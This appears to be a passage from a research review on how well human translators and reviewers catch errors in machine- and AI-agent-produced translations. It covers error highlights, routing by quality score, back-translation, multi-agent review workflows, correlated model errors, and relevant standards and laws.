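| Highlights | Text edited, Italian | Text edited, Dutch | Serious errors left, Italian | Serious errors left, Dutch |
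|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | 19 | 24 |
| From other translators' edits | 12% | 10% | 6 | 32 |
| XCOMET | 16% | 9% | 28 | 30 |
| System's uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 42 | 18 |

The group that saw highlights based on uncertainty had the largest number of serious errors in Italian and the smallest in Dutch. With three people per group, this probably reflects differences between the translators more than the effect of the highlights. Overall quality scores rose after editing in every group, with no notable difference between groups.

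The researchers also planted 13 critical errors in the drafts. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of these, and those with highlights corrected 60 to 63%. This is the experiment's best evidence that highlights help, although the general quality scores did not show this benefit.

Translators do not always consult the source when an error is highlighted. One planted error closely resembles the one in the drug leaflet. An English abstract stated that no significant differences were found between patients' principal diagnoses, and the researchers removed the negation from the translation. Three of the six translators without highlights corrected the error. XCOMET and the uncertainty method each highlighted it in both languages, but only three of six translators corrected it with XCOMET's highlights and two of six with the uncertainty method's.

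Most translators thought the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Some ignored the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing that the highlights had missed errors.

In *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) found that 12 volunteers rated their workload as lower with automatic highlights than when they marked errors in a spreadsheet. Each volunteer handled only two sentences per condition, and the researchers did not measure how many errors the volunteers caught.

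### Suggested corrections

A highlight might be more useful if it came with a proposed correction. Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues tested this in *Smarter edits?* (2026) with eight professional translators, who post-edited English-to-Dutch translations of news and medical texts. Each edited eight texts of about 200 words, two in each of four conditions.

One condition had no aids, and another had highlights from XCOMET. In the other two, the researchers highlighted every word that a language model had changed when correcting the draft. In one of these, translators could also hover over a highlight to see the model's correction and click to insert it.

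Average speed and quality were about the same in all four conditions, but six of the eight translators thought the suggestions had made them faster, and seven thought the suggestions had improved the final text. The translators accepted about half of the suggestions, with individual rates from 27% to 77%. Several liked having a second opinion or an idea for a better wording, a benefit that measuring speed would not capture.

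The translators' judgement of the highlights was also unreliable. They rated the language model's highlights as more accurate than XCOMET's, although XCOMET's more closely matched the edits made by unaided translators. An agency that chooses an aid by asking translators which they prefer may therefore not get the one that finds the most errors.

The researchers planted two critical errors in each text. Unaided translators fixed 62.5% of them. With highlights from either source they fixed 90.6%, and with suggestions 84.4%. These percentages are consistent with 32 chances to fix an error in each condition, so the results for highlights and suggestions differ by only two errors.

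The improvement is large, but the researchers added some of the highlights by hand, because XCOMET had marked only 11 of the 16 planted errors and the language model only 10. The result shows that translators notice critical errors when all of them are highlighted, but it can't show what happens to errors the software misses.

### Errors that the software leaves unmarked

In the targeting study described in the 2000 paper, pilots detected fewer targets when an automatic cue pointed to the wrong place. If highlights work the same way, translators should miss unmarked errors more often than they would without highlights.

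The Dutch results in *QE4PE* partly fit this prediction. The study compared how much translators with and without highlights edited the same marked and unmarked text. In social media posts, translators with highlights changed 7 to 11% of the unmarked text, while those without changed 15 to 17% of it. The difference was smaller in the marked text. In Italian, however, translators with highlights edited more of both the marked and the unmarked text. These figures also measure edits rather than errors, and many of the edits were matters of taste.

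The planted errors in *QE4PE* are a more direct test, but there are very few of them. Only four combinations of error and highlighting method left the error unmarked in both languages. In three of these, translators with highlights still corrected the error more often than those without. In the fourth, they corrected it half as often.

The largest test involved a related job, marking errors in translations without correcting them. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators to mark German translations. Some started from error marks made by GPT-4, a language model, which they could keep, change or delete. The researchers also planted errors and made sure that GPT-4's marks did not cover them. People with GPT-4's marks found 71% of these errors and people without marks found 56%, although the prediction implies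 that people with marks would find fewer.

But these planted errors were obvious. In the published example, the end of a sentence about postponing a meeting becomes "squirrels are never", which people can notice without reading the source. The result shows that the marks did not stop people from reading the translation, but not that people kept comparing it with the source.

In 88% of the segments where GPT-4 marked no errors, annotators marked none either. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 rarely misses an error. But the figure would be the same if GPT-4 missed errors and the annotators, seeing an unmarked segment, missed them too.

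Even if unmarked errors do suffer, highlights may be worth having. The share of all errors that a translator catches is

share marked × detection rate for marked errors + share unmarked × detection rate for unmarked errors.

If the software marks 69% of the critical errors, as XCOMET did in the English–Dutch experiment, and the translator catches 91% of those, she catches about 63% of all the critical errors (0.69 × 0.91) even if she misses every unmarked one. The unaided translators caught the same share. If the software marks only 40% of the errors, which is more likely for fluent errors, she has to catch about 44% of the unmarked ones to do as well as she would without help.

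Highlights are therefore a reasonable aid where the software finds most of the serious errors. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most for the leaflet, in which the software marks some errors but misses a nearby one that reads fluently and changes the meaning.

### Aids for people who cannot read the translation

Some people have to decide whether to use a translation in a language they don't know. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied 65 doctors who didn't know Chinese. The doctors saw 28 English sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient.

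They first decided without help. Then 30 of them saw the sentences again with a label, based on quality estimation, that rated how much of the meaning the translation kept. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google had translated the Chinese back into English.

The researchers scored each decision by whether it was right and how confident the doctor was in it, on a scale from 1 to 5. A right decision made with confidence *c* earned *c*/5 and a wrong one lost *c*/5, so doctors lost the most when they were wrong and completely sure. The average score, apparently out of 100, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels and hardly changed with back-translation.

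Back-translation worked better for the dangerous errors. When instructions for taking two antibiotics were mistranslated, 94% of the doctors who had the back-translation rightly withheld the sentence, compared with 53% of those who had the label. Bilingual doctors had judged nine of the 28 translations to carry at least a moderate clinical risk, but seven of these were labelled as keeping most or all of the meaning. The labels did better on average because they helped doctors accept good translations.

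By the 2000 model's measure of risk, the back-translation may still have been the better aid. A back-translation of the leaflet would probably read "Take this medicine with aspirin", so any English reader could see the error hidden in the Spanish. But back-translation is not a reliable test, because the second translation can introduce a new error or correct one in the first. According to Mehandru and colleagues, an earlier experiment with lay users found that back-translation made people more confident without improving their results.

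The sample was also unusual because the researchers had chosen sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. A third of the translations were risky, compared with 8% of Google's Chinese translations of such instructions in earlier research that they cite. Doctors who see fewer errors might study the back-translations less closely.

A follow-up, *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), compared four aids. The 73 participants spoke English but little or no Spanish, and they judged whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were not safe to share. One aid was a table of questions that a language model had written about the English sentence. Beside each question were the answers from the original and from the back-translation, and a different colour marked answers that disagreed.

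| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Right decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The highlights were on Spanish words that the participants couldn't read, so their failure is weak evidence about highlights for translators. The more relevant result is that participants rated explanations as helpful as the question table, even though explanations more often led people to abandon a correct decision. The two aids that let people compare one English text with another worked better than the two that gave them a verdict.

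A professional translator already has both texts and can compare them herself. She needs a reason to compare them, or a checking method that requires her to read the source as well as the Spanish translation.

### Changing how people work

Other measures aim to keep people checking or to limit what they have to check. Only one of those in the table filters what the translator sees, and so might hide an error completely.

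| Measure | How it is meant to help | Highlights or filters? |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights, suggested corrections | Draw attention to doubtful words | Highlights |
| Training with failures | Gives people experience of the machine's errors | Neither |
| Whole-document display | Lets people see when sentences don't fit together | Neither |
| Required edits or confirmations | Interrupt automatic approval | Neither |
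| Planted test errors | Break up long runs of good drafts and measure detection | Neither |
| Translating first | Makes the translator read the source | Neither |
| Routing by score | Saves human attention for doubtful segments | Filters |

**Training with failures.** In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more after seeing it fail in training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group later looked up more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but still did not check everything. The equivalent for post-editors would be a practice text containing mistranslations that read fluently, followed by a list of the ones each person missed. The effect might fade after weeks of good drafts.

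Dividing a text into segments makes it harder to see problems that run across sentences. *Effects of Translator–Computer Interaction Mode and Educational Levels on Textual Coherence Quality* (Liu, Xiao and Halverson, 2026) describes an experiment by Läubli and colleagues in which 20 professionals revised wrong references between sentences, such as a pronoun that did not match its noun. They worked faster and more accurately when the text was not divided into segments. In Liu and colleagues' own study of Chinese students, dividing a text by sentence or by paragraph had a less clear effect. It affected how serious the coherence errors were, and the effect depended on the students' level of education.

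A continuous text might expose the missing "not" if another sentence in the leaflet explained that aspirin increases the risk of bleeding. It would not help if no other sentence mentioned aspirin, and it could even make the error harder to notice by encouraging the translator to read the Spanish as an ordinary text.

**Required edits or confirmations.** Making people do something before they approve a segment has not worked well. Adding "Verify" to the aid's messages did not reduce errors in Skitka's simulated flight, and participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the ones they rejected. A confirmation would be harder to give without thinking if it asked about the content. For example, the tool could ask whether the Spanish sentence allows the patient to take aspirin, then compare the translator's answer with one based on the English.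 This adapts the question table by having the translator supply an answer herself.

**Planted test errors.** An agency can add known errors to a draft, count how many the translator catches and correct the rest before delivery. If she catches a share *d* of the planted errors and corrects *n* real ones, the number of real errors left is about

*n* × (1 − *d*) / *d*.

If a checker catches six of ten planted errors and corrects 12 real ones, about eight real errors remain. This estimate is rough because, with only ten planted errors, her true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 85%. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

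Planted errors may also change how people work. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, annotators accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after one. Seeing the machine miss something obvious apparently made them more critical. That doesn't prove they checked better, because they may have rejected correct marks too. An agency that plants only nonsense words would teach its translators to look for the wrong kind of error.

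**Translating first.** A translator who has to write her own version before the draft appears must read the English. If her version begins *No tome* and the machine's begins *Tome*, the difference is easy to see. Ki and colleagues had everyone make a decision before seeing an aid, so we can't tell from their experiment whether deciding first helps. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed fewer wrong AI recommendations when the design made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. People liked these designs less.

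The main drawback is the extra time. If translating first adds 80 seconds per sentence, it adds more than 22 hours to a text of 1,000 sentences, and the draft no longer saves any time. Limiting the rule to 30 warnings and doses would add 40 minutes, which is practical for a drug leaflet.

### Sending only doubtful segments to a person

In routing, the automatic approval described earlier, the company sends segments that score below a threshold to a translator and releases the rest. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, explain how to choose the threshold using a sample in which people have already identified the faulty segments. For each possible threshold, the company counts how many faulty segments it would release and how many good ones it would send for review. Lowering one of these numbers usually raises the other.

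They also measured how well the scores separate faulty segments from good ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen faulty segment gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5. For Chinese–English translation, the best of their scoring systems reached 0.81 on the output of the weakest of three translation systems but only 0.72 on that of the strongest. For English–German, a scoring system based on GPT-4 likewise fell from 0.83 to 0.69. The data date from 2023, and newer scoring systems may do better, but the translations they have to score are also better.

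Zouhar and colleagues tried a similar filter. Leaving out the roughly 24% of segments in which GPT-4 had found no errors hardly changed their ranking of translation systems. Yet annotators had marked at least one error in 12% of those segments, or almost 3% of all segments. Many of these errors may have been minor, but a missed error that hardly affects a ranking could still harm a patient who reads the leaflet.

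Garland and Berger calculate the number of errors left on the assumption that reviewers correct every error they receive. The evidence from post-editing makes this optimistic. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of those errors, the number of faulty segments left is

faulty segments × (1 − share sent to a reviewer × *d*).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 segments are faulty, and a company sends a translator 300 segments, including 80 of the faulty ones. If she corrects all 80, 20 faulty segments remain. If she catches 60% of them, she corrects 48 and 52 remain. Checking all 1,000 segments at the same detection rate would leave 40. Sending her only 300 segments therefore reduces the checking by 70% but leaves 12 more faulty segments.

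Her detection rate might rise, because more than a quarter of the segments she receives are now faulty, compared with a tenth before, and people watch a machine more closely when they keep finding errors. If she caught 75% of the errors in the segments sent to her, routing would leave 40 faulty segments too. Complacency research therefore gives a reason to expect that routing improves the checking of doubtful segments. Routing doesn't improve the checking of the 700 segments that nobody reads, which could include a fluent sentence with a lost "not".

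Companies can also use systems, such as those described in *RouteLMT* (2026), that send doubtful segments to a larger language model instead of a translator. The larger model may correct the errors, but nobody will know how often it fails to unless someone reads a sample of its output.

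## What a human can check when AI agents translate and review

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal in several steps and can use tools such as a glossary or a web search. In an agentic translation workflow, agents do the jobs of a translator, a reviser and an editor, so they have already drafted, criticised and corrected the text by the time a person opens it.

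### Four agents and a contract

Briva-Iglesias (2025), in *Are AI agents the new machine translation frontier?*, modelled a workflow on the way international organisations handle legal texts. It translated an English contract of 2,547 words into Spanish in four steps:

1. A translator agent writes a draft.
2. An adequacy reviewer checks the draft's terms and facts and suggests corrections.
3. At the same time, a fluency reviewer suggests ways to make the Spanish clearer and more coherent.
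4. An editor agent receives both sets of suggestions, settles any conflicts between them and writes the final version.

If the draft of the drug leaflet says *Tome este medicamento con aspirina* ("Take this medicine with aspirin"), the adequacy reviewer should notice that the "not" is missing, and the editor should restore it. The fluency reviewer has no reason to object, because the sentence is correct Spanish. If the adequacy reviewer misses the omission, the editor gets no warning, and the translator receives a sentence that three agents have already approved.

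The agents had no tools, so within each version of the workflow they were the same language model with different instructions. Two versions used DeepSeek R1, a large model, and two used the smaller GPT-4o mini. A professional translator scored their output from 1 to 4, along with translations by DeepL and Google Translate.

The agent versions that used the large model scored highest for adequacy, at 3.68 and 3.69. Those that used the small model scored 3.47 and 3.44, below both conventional systems, so adding reviewers did not make up for using a small model. The evaluator ranked the best agent version first or tied for first on 64 of the 100 segments, compared with 56 for Google Translate.

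Briva-Iglesias concluded that several agents produced better translations than a single-agent system. But he did not test DeepSeek R1 translating alone, so the advantage could have come from the model rather than the reviewing. His pilot also covered one contract in one language pair, with one evaluator, and nobody post-edited the results.

### What the extra agents add

Briva-Iglesias and Dogru (2025) compared five translation systems in *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*. Three were Google Translate, the language model GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers. The other two were workflows that used GPT-4o for translator, reviewer and editor agents. In one workflow each agent worked once, and in the other the agents could go through up to three rounds of revision. Experienced translators rated the systems' translations of a 537-word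 contract and a 116-word news text.

| System | Adequacy, Spanish | Adequacy, Catalan | Adequacy, Turkish | Cost of the Spanish translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 3.81 | 3.56 | 3.64 | $0.038 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3.83 | 3.67 | 3.50 | $0.014 |
| o1-preview | 3.92 | 3.94 | 3.86 | not available |
| GPT-4o agents, one round | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.64 | $0.052 |
| GPT-4o agents, up to three rounds | 3.86 | 3.72 | 3.56 | $0.189 |

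The agents beat GPT-4o alone in five of the six comparisons, by at most 0.14 points. Switching to a better model helped more. In Turkish, the agents that worked in several rounds tended to drift from the source, although Briva-Iglesias and Dogru acknowledged technical flaws in that workflow.

The two workflows processed roughly five and fifteen times as much text as a single pass, which the researchers considered a serious obstacle to wider use. But even the most expensive translation, of 653 words, cost only 23 cents. A translator paid six cents a word would charge about $39, so a company hoping to save on human work has little reason to avoid agents because of price.

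In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) evaluate a commercial system from Welocalize, the translation company they work for. The system gives a language model the source, an existing translation, style rules and examples of approved translations, and the model corrects the translation. The researchers scored 71,262 segments in ten languages automatically, and 60 professional translators judged a sample of 6,618 without knowing which system had produced which version.

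When the model edited Google Translate's output, the translators ranked the edited version first in 57% of their judgements and the unedited version first in 44%. The edited version also had about a third fewer serious errors.

The company's usual set-up did worse, with slightly more serious errors than unedited Google Translate. It used the same model for editing but started from translation memory matches when they were available. Inexact matches made up 19% of the segments but accounted for 33% of the serious errors. Translation tools often mark where an inexact match differs from the new source, but after a model has edited the match, the translator might see only a fluent sentence.

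Texts about medical devices were the hardest, where even the better set-up left 0.22 serious errors per segment, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 in the other fields. The translators were looking for errors so they could rate the systems, so the study doesn't show how many they would have caught while post-editing.

Newer systems can review their own work. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard et al., 2026) describes a model from the company Cohere that drafts a translation, marks the errors and then corrects them. On texts from the 2026 WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems, reviewing its own work raised the model's score from 83.6 to 84.4, as judged by another language model. In a separate test, its success rate in using prescribed terms fell from 89.7% to 87.9%.

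Kocmi and colleagues report that an early version of their model translated more than 90% of its training documents without a major error, according to an automatic judge. They also report that human annotators found a major error in 24% of the WMT segments translated by a different strong system. The average error rate therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of the text. A translator who has learned from easy manuals to expect few errors may be badly prepared for a difficult contract.

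An agent's approval may add little assurance. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), agents matched passages of classical texts in Pali, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan with their English translations, and an auditing agent reviewed the results. The auditor cleared 437 of the 452 outputs at its first review. Major defects fell from nine to six, and minor ones from 59 to 53. There were few defects to find, but most of them remained after the audit.

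### How the checker's job changes

Agents may leave the translator with fewer visible clues to errors, because a fluency reviewer removes the clumsy phrases that might have made her check the English. If the agents remove style errors more reliably than meaning errors, she will be able to find a larger share of the remaining errors only by comparing the translation with the source. The production study gives only mixed support for this. Accuracy errors made up 29% of all errors in the company's usual AI-edited output and 23% in Google Translate's, but 24% when the model had edited Google's output.

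The translator also doesn't see all the decisions. She still confirms or edits one sentence, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale, but the agents have already made many corrections without her approval, so the degree of automation has risen although her task looks the same. The adequacy reviewer may have suggested restoring the missing *No* and the editor may have rejected the suggestion, which she could discover only from a record of their exchange.

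Such a record can be long. In the Spanish benchmark, the agents that worked in several rounds generated about 13 times as much text as GPT-4o did alone. Reading all of it could take longer than translating the contract. A tool could show only the suggestions the editor rejected, but a translator might then assume the other sentences were safe, as she might with error highlights.

#### What an approval is worth

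A human translator may treat the agents' review as a second opinion. How much it should reassure her depends on which errors the reviewing agent can catch. Suppose that one draft sentence in 50 has a serious error and that the reviewing agent never objects to a correct sentence. About one approved sentence in 246 will have a serious error if the reviewing agent catches 80% of them, and about one in 62 if it catches only 20% because it shares most of the translator agent's weaknesses.

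In the earlier example of rational checking, a comparison was worth making if more than one item in 160 was wrong. By that standard, the translator could reasonably skip the comparison after the first reviewer's approval but not after the second's. Both approvals look the same to her, so she can't tell whether to skip it unless someone has measured the reviewer's detection rate on similar texts.

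Research on language models suggests that AI translators and reviewers may share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

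Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared a model from OpenAI with several from Anthropic on 46 difficult questions and found that both companies' models made some of the same confident errors. The sample is small, and the researchers called this part of their work exploratory.

These tests used questions with a few fixed answers, but a sentence can be mistranslated in many ways. If an agent drops a "not", the same model may detect the error on a second reading. But if the model gets the meaning of an idiom or a legal term wrong, a reviewer built on the same model is likely to get it wrong too.

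Models may also rate their own work too highly. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a judge inside a system for translating classical texts gave scores 1.94 to 6.79 points higher than a separate judge did. The researchers attribute this to self-preference, though a generally more lenient judge could produce the same gap. *M-GATE* (2026) found only a small effect, mostly in one of its three judges, but its method could not detect a bias that all three shared.

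The language may explain part of the disagreement. According to *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), a model's text has few distinctive patterns in widely used languages. In languages with little training data, the model uses a narrow set of patterns and then scores text containing them more favourably. For a leaflet in Spanish, shared misunderstandings are therefore probably a greater danger than self-preference.

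A weak reviewer can also make the translator it trains worse. Kocmi and colleagues used a language model's judgements as the reward in one training stage, and their system got worse in a few languages with little data. They attributed this to the judge's weakness in those languages and added another stage to correct the decline.

#### More text for each person

If agents leave less to correct, companies may expect each person to handle more text, which would add to the pressure of low rates and deadlines. A translator who spends 40 seconds on each segment gets through 90 an hour. If her company thinks 15 seconds is enough for text that agents have reviewed, it will expect 240, and she will no longer have time to spend half a minute comparing each segment with the source.

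None of these experiments measured such a change in workload, but companies already use AI widely enough for the change to matter. Massey (2025), in *Agency, Competence and GenAI in Translation and Translator Education*, cites the 2025 European industry survey, in which AI use stood at 34% for language companies and 43% for freelancers. They used it mainly in place of machine translation, and next most often for editing and quality assurance. Massey lists guarding against excessive trust in AI as one of the skills translators now need.

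### Agents that help the translator check

Agents can also work under the translator's direction. *CHORUS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool with seven agents that each examine one aspect of a draft, such as accuracy, terminology or style. The translator sees each agent's suggestion separately and decides what to use, so the translator makes more of the decisions than in a workflow that delivers only a finished text.

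Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators used both the tool and an ordinary chat window to revise drafts by GPT-5.3. With the tool, they took about a third less time, had a lower workload and produced translations that scored higher on automatic measures. They thought the tool made problems easier to inspect and helped them catch some they might have missed.

Wang and colleagues did not plant errors or count how many the translators caught. They also measured only active editing time, which may leave out time spent reading. The time saved could therefore have come from less typing and prompting, less checking, or both.

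The tool gives more prominence to agents that match the translator's recent work, which could affect what translators check. Someone who has been polishing style, for example, may see the accuracy agent lower in the list. That agent is still available, and a chart shows which aspects have had the least attention. Many participants used the chart to rebalance their work. Wang and colleagues still warn against relying too heavily on the agents' suggestions in high-stakes work.

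Agents can also explain their corrections. If an agent noted that the English instruction is not to take the two drugs together, the translator would know what to check in the source. But an agent can explain a wrong choice just as fluently, and in Ki and colleagues' experiment such explanations led some people to abandon correct decisions.

*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports interviews with 19 professional translators. Several worried that machine translation and language models were intruding on human verification. The concern is reasonable, but a workflow that intrudes on human checking may still produce safer texts if it removes enough errors first.

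Suppose a translator used to catch 60% of the errors in a machine's draft, so 40% reached the reader. If agents now remove 75% of the errors before she opens the draft, only 25% reach the reader even if she approves everything unread. If the agents remove only a third, which is roughly how much serious errors fell when Welocalize's model edited Google's output, she must catch at least 40% of the remaining errors to do as well as before. That could be difficult if the remaining errors are the hardest to see.

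The research lacks a measurement of how many errors people catch in text that agents have reviewed. The evidence that agents improve translations comes from raters and automatic scores, and the evidence of shared errors comes mostly from exam questions. The prediction that translators will check less after an agent's review is based on research on other kinds of automation and on students who post-edited ordinary drafts.

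### What standards and laws require

Two international standards, a US health regulation and the EU's AI Act are relevant to human checking. However, they apply to different organisations, and only one specifically requires by law that a person review machine translation.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 18587:2017 | Companies that adopt it or agree to it in a contract | Full post-editing by a competent person | Current, under revision |
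| ISO 17100:2015 | The same | Revision of a translation by a second person | Current, under revision |
| US Section 1557 rule | Health programmes with federal funding, among others | Review of certain machine translations by a qualified human translator | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A design that allows effective human oversight | Adopted, not yet applicable |

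The current ISO standard for post-editing applies only to content processed by machine translation systems (ISO, 2017). The title of the draft next edition refers instead to "non-human translation output", which more clearly includes the work of language models and agents. The German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

The British trade association ATC reports that the revision introduces the term "automated post-editing" and adds a clause to help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing. But according to DIN's description of its scope, the standard would still cover only post-editing by people, so a company could not meet it by having one agent correct another's translation.

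ISO 17100 still excludes post-edited machine translation, as DIN's *prEN ISO 17100 rev* confirms. ISO has approved work on a new edition, and a working group has prepared a draft. Until ISO publishes the new edition, a company that uses agents cannot claim to follow ISO 17100 merely because a human post-edits their output.

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care. Under a 2024 regulation, a machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" when the text is critical to the rights, benefits or access of someone with limited English, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). Review by an AI agent does not satisfy this rule, however well the agent performs.

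The rule covers the US health department, recipients of federal financial assistance, and bodies set up under part of the Act, according to the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025). A hospital with federal funding would therefore need a human to review a machine translation of the blood thinner's leaflet before giving it to patients. The rule would cover the drug company only if it belonged to one of these groups.

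A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, and the health department published a notice about the decision in June 2026. Those parts extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. The ruling left in place the requirement for human review of machine translation.

The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the EU AI Act's duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Awareness may help only partly, since teaching students about the bias in Skitka's experiment reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

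*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much responsibility on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A duty to make people aware of the bias is also hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the translation company decides how many segments each person has to check.

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has one of the sensitive uses the Act lists. Ordinary translation software probably meets neither condition, though a translation function could be part of a larger high-risk system. The law firm Garrigues reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI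 Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

### Can a required check give false assurance?

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. These laws assume that people will catch a system's errors, but research often finds that they don't. Having a human involved then makes it easier to justify using a faulty system and to blame the person who was supposed to correct it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly reports that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result.

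A hospital's professional translators might leave four serious errors per 1,000 segments in its discharge instructions. If the hospital switches to AI agents that leave 20 and hires a reviewer who catches 60% of them, eight will reach patients. The hospital could truthfully report that human review removed more than half of the machine's errors, but patients would receive twice as many errors as before.

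The main reply is that the alternative may be worse. If the hospital would otherwise have used the agents' translations unchecked, the reviewer prevents 12 errors. If it would have given patients instructions only in English, even an imperfect translation might help them. The Czech experiment by Zouhar and colleagues also showed that human translation is not always the safer alternative.

A required human review also gives one person the duty to examine the translation and, if her employer supports her, the power to stop its use. Without that requirement, a company could treat an AI agent's approval as sufficient. The review protects patients only if the reviewer has the time and skill to find errors, and the Section 1557 provision does not specify how closely she must compare the translation with the original or what share of the errors she should catch.

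Green proposed that before adopting a system, institutions should have to justify using it and show that people can oversee it, and that the decision should be open to democratic review. A hospital could show that its reviewers can oversee translation agents by planting errors of meaning in a sample of the agents' translations and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal working speed.
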